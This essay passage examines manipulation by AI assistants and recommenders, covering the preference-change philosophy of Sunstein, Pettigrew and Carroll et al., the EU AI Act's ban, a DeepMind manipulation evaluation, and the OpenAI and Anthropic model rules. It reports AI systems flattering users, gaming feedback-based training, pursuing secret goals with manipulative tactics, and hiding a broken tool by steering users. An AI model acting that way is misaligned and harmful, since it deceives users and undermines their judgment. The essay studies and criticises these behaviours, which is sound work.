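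Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three cases. In the first, the nudge helps people satisfy clear preferences they already have, as a sign might help a visitor find the exit. In the second, the nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it. Sunstein concedes that in this third case the "as judged by themselves" standard doesn't pick out a single answer without further work.

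When Alice first asked for help, her problem was self-control. The assistant that soothed her left her content, but one that coached her to eat well might have left her grateful. If 95% of people would approve afterwards of whichever assistant they had used, their approval gives a developer no reason to build one rather than the other. The case resembles that of the chatbot that would have agreed with both the woman and her brother, except that here the assistant has influenced the person judging it as well as her judgment.

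Sugden (2016) thinks the "as judged by themselves" standard is unstable even for nudges that leave people's values alone. In a reply to Sunstein, he argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the standard and would be less persuasive if it kept to either. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a passage from the reply about Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. The standard could refer either to a latent preference that Thomas had all along, which Sugden considers psychologically ungrounded, or to his actual preference afterwards. Sugden also says the nudge need not change what Thomas prefers, since the doctor might just direct his attention to the operation's benefits. If so, Thomas's approval may last only as long as he sees the decision that way.

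The problem is greater when the choice changes someone's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, following the philosopher L. A. Paul, that a transformative experience, such as falling in love for the first time, teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences and goals. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that people might be happy whichever option they choose, so their own judgment can't show which was better for them. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, but it may be impossible to compare the two lives on one scale, whereas a doctor could at least measure Alice's blood pressure.

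*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) addresses the worry that people may judge a nudge legitimate only because it has changed their values. Carroll and colleagues summarise his proposal as requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Alice's assistant fails this test because she would have been horrified beforehand, and Bob's feed fails it too.

Diana's trainer might pass Pettigrew's test even though Diana objects while she is tired. Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at one moment from an overall judgment that gives some weight to the person's values at other times, and his test uses the overall judgment. Diana might say from the couch, "I don't want to, but I know I'll be glad, so keep asking." Bob is unlikely to say anything similar about the conspiracy theories, so the test could separate two cases that the scores alone can't.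 Carroll and colleagues doubt that momentary values and overall judgments can be separated so neatly, because the −100 that Bob gives to conspiracy theories may already include his opinion of the person he would become.

Approval beforehand is imperfect too, because someone who has never had a child, or never lived without a constant worry, can't fully know what they are agreeing to. People also resist some changes that they later have good reason to value. A teenager who hates a compulsory music class may love music at thirty, and it would be strange to call the teacher's influence illegitimate because the teenager objected.

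So later approval doesn't justify an influence by itself, but it can count in its favour. It counts for more when the person could also have come to disapprove. Many of the music teacher's former students still dislike music and say so. It counts for less when the influence works by removing the concern that would have led the person to object, as it did with Alice. It also matters whether the person can explain what they learned. The thirty-year-old can point to something in the music, while Alice can say only that she no longer worries, unless she has also learned something true about her health.

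### Who would undo the change

In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob's change is easy to reverse, because he returns to his original views if the feed does nothing for one step. But once he is a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing scores −100 by his current standards, so he won't ask for it, and a feed that maximises his satisfaction won't choose it. Bob's original views led him to object to the change and would give him a reason to reverse it, but he no longer holds them.

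An "undo" button therefore offers little protection against a change in wants, so the developer would have to arrange the reversal in advance. For example, an assistant could stop its soothing messages for a month and then ask Alice again what help she wants. If her worries returned, her contentment had depended on the messages. If she stayed content, the change could still be illegitimate, since the effects of manipulation can last too. Comparing her with similar people whose assistants had never soothed them would show how much of the change the assistant caused.

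Stopping the messages may restore Alice's original wants without repairing her health after a year of fast food. It also takes away something she currently values. If nobody told her about the break beforehand, she could fairly complain that the developer was manipulating her again, this time in the direction it preferred.

### Asking people how they want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to measuring every change against a person's initial tastes or against random recommendations, because people welcome some of the changes a system causes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that gradually brought this about would help the author, and one that prevented it would leave the author with an unwanted taste.

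Ashton and Franklin propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A person with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes something and dislikes liking it. People also care how their preferences change. They generally approve of changes that come from seeking knowledge or experience themselves, and disapprove of changes that someone else imposes without permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's tastes, it could ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers in advance. The comparison is imperfect because a rating describes a film's content, while the recommender would have to predict how an item will affect a particular user.

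Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model of Bob and Diana can express meta-preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting people score the change from one reward function to another. Diana could then give a high score to becoming energetic, and Bob could give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist, even if their other scores stayed the same.

Ashton and Franklin note that a system might also change a person's meta-preferences, and then change their preferences with their approval. They leave open how easy this would be, but argue that meta-preferences are more stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. Alice's case suggests that a personal assistant could have more effect than a restaurant. She enjoyed fast food but felt guilty about it, and the assistant removed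 the guilt. If it had asked her afterwards whether she was happy with her tastes, she would have said yes.

The assistant should therefore ask Alice how she wants to change before it has had much influence on her, and keep her answer where its own training can't alter it. It also has to leave her some way to change her mind, or it will lock her into that answer. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people who follow a recipe or a prescribed course of study give up some freedom to reach a goal. People often do this, but they can usually stop.

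Alice could set the terms herself when she makes her first request. She might forbid the assistant from trying to make her care less about her health, and tell it that if she asks for fast food, it should show her what she wrote and wait until the next day. If she still wants the burger then, the assistant should order it.

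## What the law and developers' rules forbid

Alice can set terms for her own assistant, but most people have no say in how a company builds or trains the system they use. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act protects them against the most harmful kinds of manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

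### Four conditions

The first proposal for the ban covered only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the final wording into four conditions:

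1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
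4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if all four hold and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly for people to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. A technique can be unlawful even if people notice it, provided they can't control or resist its influence.

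The third condition requires more than a minor influence, and ordinary persuasion doesn't meet it. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond. But if a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, authorities can consider those individuals instead. This would matter for a chatbot like the one that targeted only the most susceptible 2% of users, because an average user would have received good advice.

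The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

### A question, a default and a flatterer

The table gives the likely result under each condition for three cases. In the first, a company rewords a question for paid raters so that more of them choose supportive answers. In the second, a film service infers a user's tastes and preselects "love" for action films. In the third, a chatbot trained on users' ratings learns to flatter them.

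| Condition | Reworded question | Preselected taste | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Probably not met | Met | Met |
| Banned kind of technique | Probably not met | Arguable | Probably met |
| Informed decision appreciably impaired | Probably not met | Probably not met | Depends on the conversation |
| Significant harm | Not met for the raters | Not met | Depends on the conversation |

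The reworded question doesn't meet the first condition, because an ordinary rating form isn't an AI system. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. The European Commission says developers are free during that phase to experiment with techniques that might count as manipulative in a consumer product. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is harder to apply when a company collects ratings to improve a chatbot it already sells.

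Even without the exclusion, a rater who can read the question and answer it truthfully has probably not lost the ability to make an informed decision. The raters also come to no harm. The Act counts harm to other people, so harm to a user of the finished chatbot might matter in principle, but it would be difficult to trace that harm back through the chatbot and the reward model to a rater's distorted choice. The company would still be responsible for the chatbot it released.

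The preselected taste is part of a product, so the Act applies. A visible default isn't subliminal, but it could be manipulative if the company chose it because people tend to leave defaults alone. If a designer had fixed the default by hand, the company could argue that the AI system wasn't using any technique. In any case, a few unwanted action films aren't a significant harm.

The same design could be dangerous in a health app. Suppose the app infers that a user has never reacted badly to a medicine, preselects "no" when it asks about past reactions, and recommends a dose on that basis. A user who skims past the question could become seriously ill. This default is as visible and easy to change as the one for films, but it might meet all four conditions.

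Other EU laws still apply when the Act's ban doesn't. Under data protection law, for example, a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to the use of personal data, even if no one is harmed. A company that preselected "yes" to training on a user's conversations couldn't treat that answer as consent.

The flattering chatbot comes closest to falling under the ban. The European Commission mentions that a system can learn manipulative techniques because these can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also describes a well-being chatbot that is meant to promote healthy habits but exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider meant well.

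A chatbot that praised a real pharmacist's plan to sell her stock for lottery tickets might also qualify, since the likely harm includes financial ruin. The case of the woman who quarrelled with her brother is less clear. The chatbot has impaired her judgment if she takes its automatic agreement as evidence, but a worse relationship with her brother may not be a significant harm in the legal sense. A cheerful goodbye that earns the chatbot a heart clearly wouldn't qualify.

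### Effects that nobody intended

The third condition covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody intended the chatbot to distort people's decisions. This avoids much of the dispute over whether manipulation requires intent.

The European Commission interprets "purposefully" in the second condition as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so, and says the system itself can deploy them. In support, it cites the paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues that discusses manipulation without intent. A court might read the word more strictly, as requiring intent, especially since the Commission also says the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

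Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A chatbot that occasionally invents facts may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive uses such as health. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore have a better defence if it had tested for flattery before release. OpenAI had not done this for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

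The rule gives companies a reason to look for manipulation they didn't plan, but it has two large gaps. It doesn't cover a chatbot that repeatedly tries to manipulate people but is unlikely to succeed. It also doesn't cover successful manipulation that harms each person only slightly, because the Commission says that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. If a chatbot used false urgency to get a million users to spend €10 more than they would have, they would lose €10 million altogether, but probably none of them would have suffered significant harm.

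### Attempts and successes

Applying such a rule requires evidence of how a chatbot affects people. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which measured both how often a model tried to manipulate people and how often they changed their minds. The paper defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes manipulation from nudging and treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

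On this definition, manipulation always causes "process harm" because it fails to respect people's ability to deliberate. It can also cause "outcome harm" if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think evaluations before release should also examine the process, partly because a model's behaviour is easier to observe at that stage than its eventual effects on the public.

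Nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For one of these groups, the instructions also required particular manipulative tactics, and for the other they prohibited invented information and deception.

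Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could stake a smaller bonus on their chosen investments.

To measure attempts at manipulation, another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of the replies from the model that had a secret goal but no instructions to use these tactics.

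Using them more than three times as often didn't make the model detectably more successful in the policy studies. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The other subjects gave a less tidy picture:

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model with only a secret goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Beat the cards at strengthening and reversing views, and at getting people to agree to sign a petition | The same, with no significant difference between the two |
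| **Finance** | Beat the cards at strengthening and reversing views, and at getting people to stake money | The same, but strengthened fewer people's views |
| **Health** | Reversed more people's views than the cards did | Strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did |

Some tactics may have backfired. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while disparaging other groups and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more change. These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model might also have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade people.

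The results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States. A company that tested a chatbot only on Americans would therefore know little about its effects in India.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy", because a change of mind doesn't show that manipulation caused it. People who talked to the model may have changed their minds because they found a conversation more engaging than a set of cards, or because they heard better arguments. The experiment had no group that talked to an openly partisan model that used only sound reasons. Such a group would have helped to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

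The evaluation can't establish all four of the Act's conditions either. Counting tactics provides evidence about the second condition, and changes in people's decisions are relevant to the third. But the researchers couldn't ethically cause the significant harm that the fourth condition requires, so they used small amounts of money and fictitious supplements. An authority would have to estimate how the same influence might affect someone with savings to lose.

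A flattering chatbot might also do well in this evaluation, because flattery isn't among the eight tactics. The model in the experiments had instructions to pursue a goal, but a chatbot trained on users' ratings may have learned to please people without being told to. To find this kind of influence, a developer would have to add flattery to the list and test the chatbot in normal use.

### What companies tell their models

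Developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising certain views. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

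OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. None of the listed changes directly addresses manipulation, although the guidance on false premises could affect how readily a model agrees with a user's mistake.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids the assistant to lie or covertly pursue a goal that materially influences its behaviour "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level", unless it is explicitly instructed to. That level may be OpenAI, the business that built a product on the model, or the user. So the business can consent to an influence that the user doesn't know about. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and the assistant tells a user that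 it opposes the policy. OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction, but adds that some intentional deception by businesses breaks its usage policies.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude itself. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that the document sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them.

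Under the constitution, Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or if it would expect the person to be upset to find out. This test always concerns the person being influenced, so a business's consent isn't enough. But it only requires Claude to consider what would happen if that person knew, whereas OpenAI's rule requires actual disclosure, though possibly to someone else.

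Either rule would forbid what the chatbot did when it talked users out of a trip to New York to hide a broken booking tool, but only if the chatbot could recognise what it was doing. This is a serious limitation, because a model that justified harmful advice as good for the user, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues nearly always did, might be willing to disclose its influence. A developer therefore has to apply the disclosure test from outside, for instance by showing users how the chatbot would have answered someone with the opposite opinion.

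Both documents are about what a model does, and neither sets rules for how a company should question its raters. OpenAI writes that the body of the *Model Spec* is "direct instructions to the model", and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a framework for model behaviour. The rules in these documents would therefore not apply to an employee who wrote a loaded question for raters.

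*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. The constitution can therefore help determine which answers training rewards, but that doesn't make it a standard for how to ask people what they think of those answers.

This omission also affects the rules. OpenAI says some changes to the *Model Spec* in September 2025 drew on input it collected from the public. If the wording of the questions influenced the answers, it may also have influenced what the company now tells its models to do.

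### Older rules for people who ask questions

University researchers who want to mislead people in an experiment usually need permission from an ethics committee. In the United States, the principles for this review come largely from the 1979 Belmont Report, which called for respect for persons, a favourable balance of benefits and risks, and fairness in choosing subjects. Researchers normally have to explain a study and get each person's consent. A committee can allow them to withhold information if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and people's rights and welfare don't suffer. Where appropriate, the researchers must give participants an explanation afterwards.

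In the DeepMind evaluation, for example, Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, investment funds and supplements, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to check whether the groups existed. An internal committee chaired by independent academics supervised the research. At the end, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz to check that they had understood it. The quiz is useful because people often fail to understand a disclosure.

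An ethics committee would probably approve an experiment that showed each rater one of two harmless wordings of a question, even if the raters learned about the other only later. It would be more cautious about an experiment in which a chatbot flattered people with gambling problems. It could ask the researchers to exclude vulnerable people, limit the length of the conversations and watch for signs of distress. The committee can require these precautions before the experiment starts, whereas an authority enforcing the AI Act will often learn about a chatbot only after its release.

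But many companies don't need this permission. The American rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and they mainly bind institutions that receive federal money. Collecting ratings to improve a product usually falls outside them. In 2012, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread between people. The users had agreed only to the site's general terms. Cornell University, whose researchers helped analyse the results, decided its ethics board didn't have to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

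The European Commission says that AI research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards even where the Act doesn't apply. A developer that took this seriously could ask an independent committee to review its rating forms, including those for raters whom the Act's ban doesn't protect. The committee could ask why the developer chose each wording, what it would tell raters about the wording, and whether raters could withdraw their answers before training.

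Survey researchers have a narrower rule that doesn't require proof of harm. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, their main professional body in the United States, condemns push polls, which are political campaigning disguised as surveys. A caller might ask, "Would you be less likely to vote for Smith if you knew that Smith had been investigated for fraud?" Even if Smith was never investigated, the voter now associates the name with fraud. The campaign typically calls far more people than a survey would need and doesn't analyse their answers.

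A push poll pretends to be a survey, but the campaign is asking in order to spread a claim rather than to learn something. A negative question alone doesn't make a survey a push poll. Campaigns also test criticisms of candidates on a proper sample of voters to see which ones are persuasive, and pollsters generally accept this as research. Pretending to conduct a survey also exploits people's willingness to answer real ones.

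A push pollster wants to change voters' opinions and has no use for their answers. A company that rewords a question for its raters isn't running a push poll, because it wants their answers. If it chose the wording to get a particular result, it would be guilty of nearly the reverse, since it may not care whether the raters' opinions change. The film service also uses the answers it collects, though a default can bias them.

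A chatbot could conduct something much more like a push poll. Suppose it asks a customer who is about to cancel a subscription, "Would you still leave if you knew that other services lose people's files?" If the company wrote this question to frighten customers and never looked at their answers, it would be using a push pollster's method. If the chatbot instead learned to ask the question because it kept people subscribed, nobody would have intended to frighten customers. Article 5(1)(a) could still cover the effect, but only if staying subscribed did the customer significant harm.
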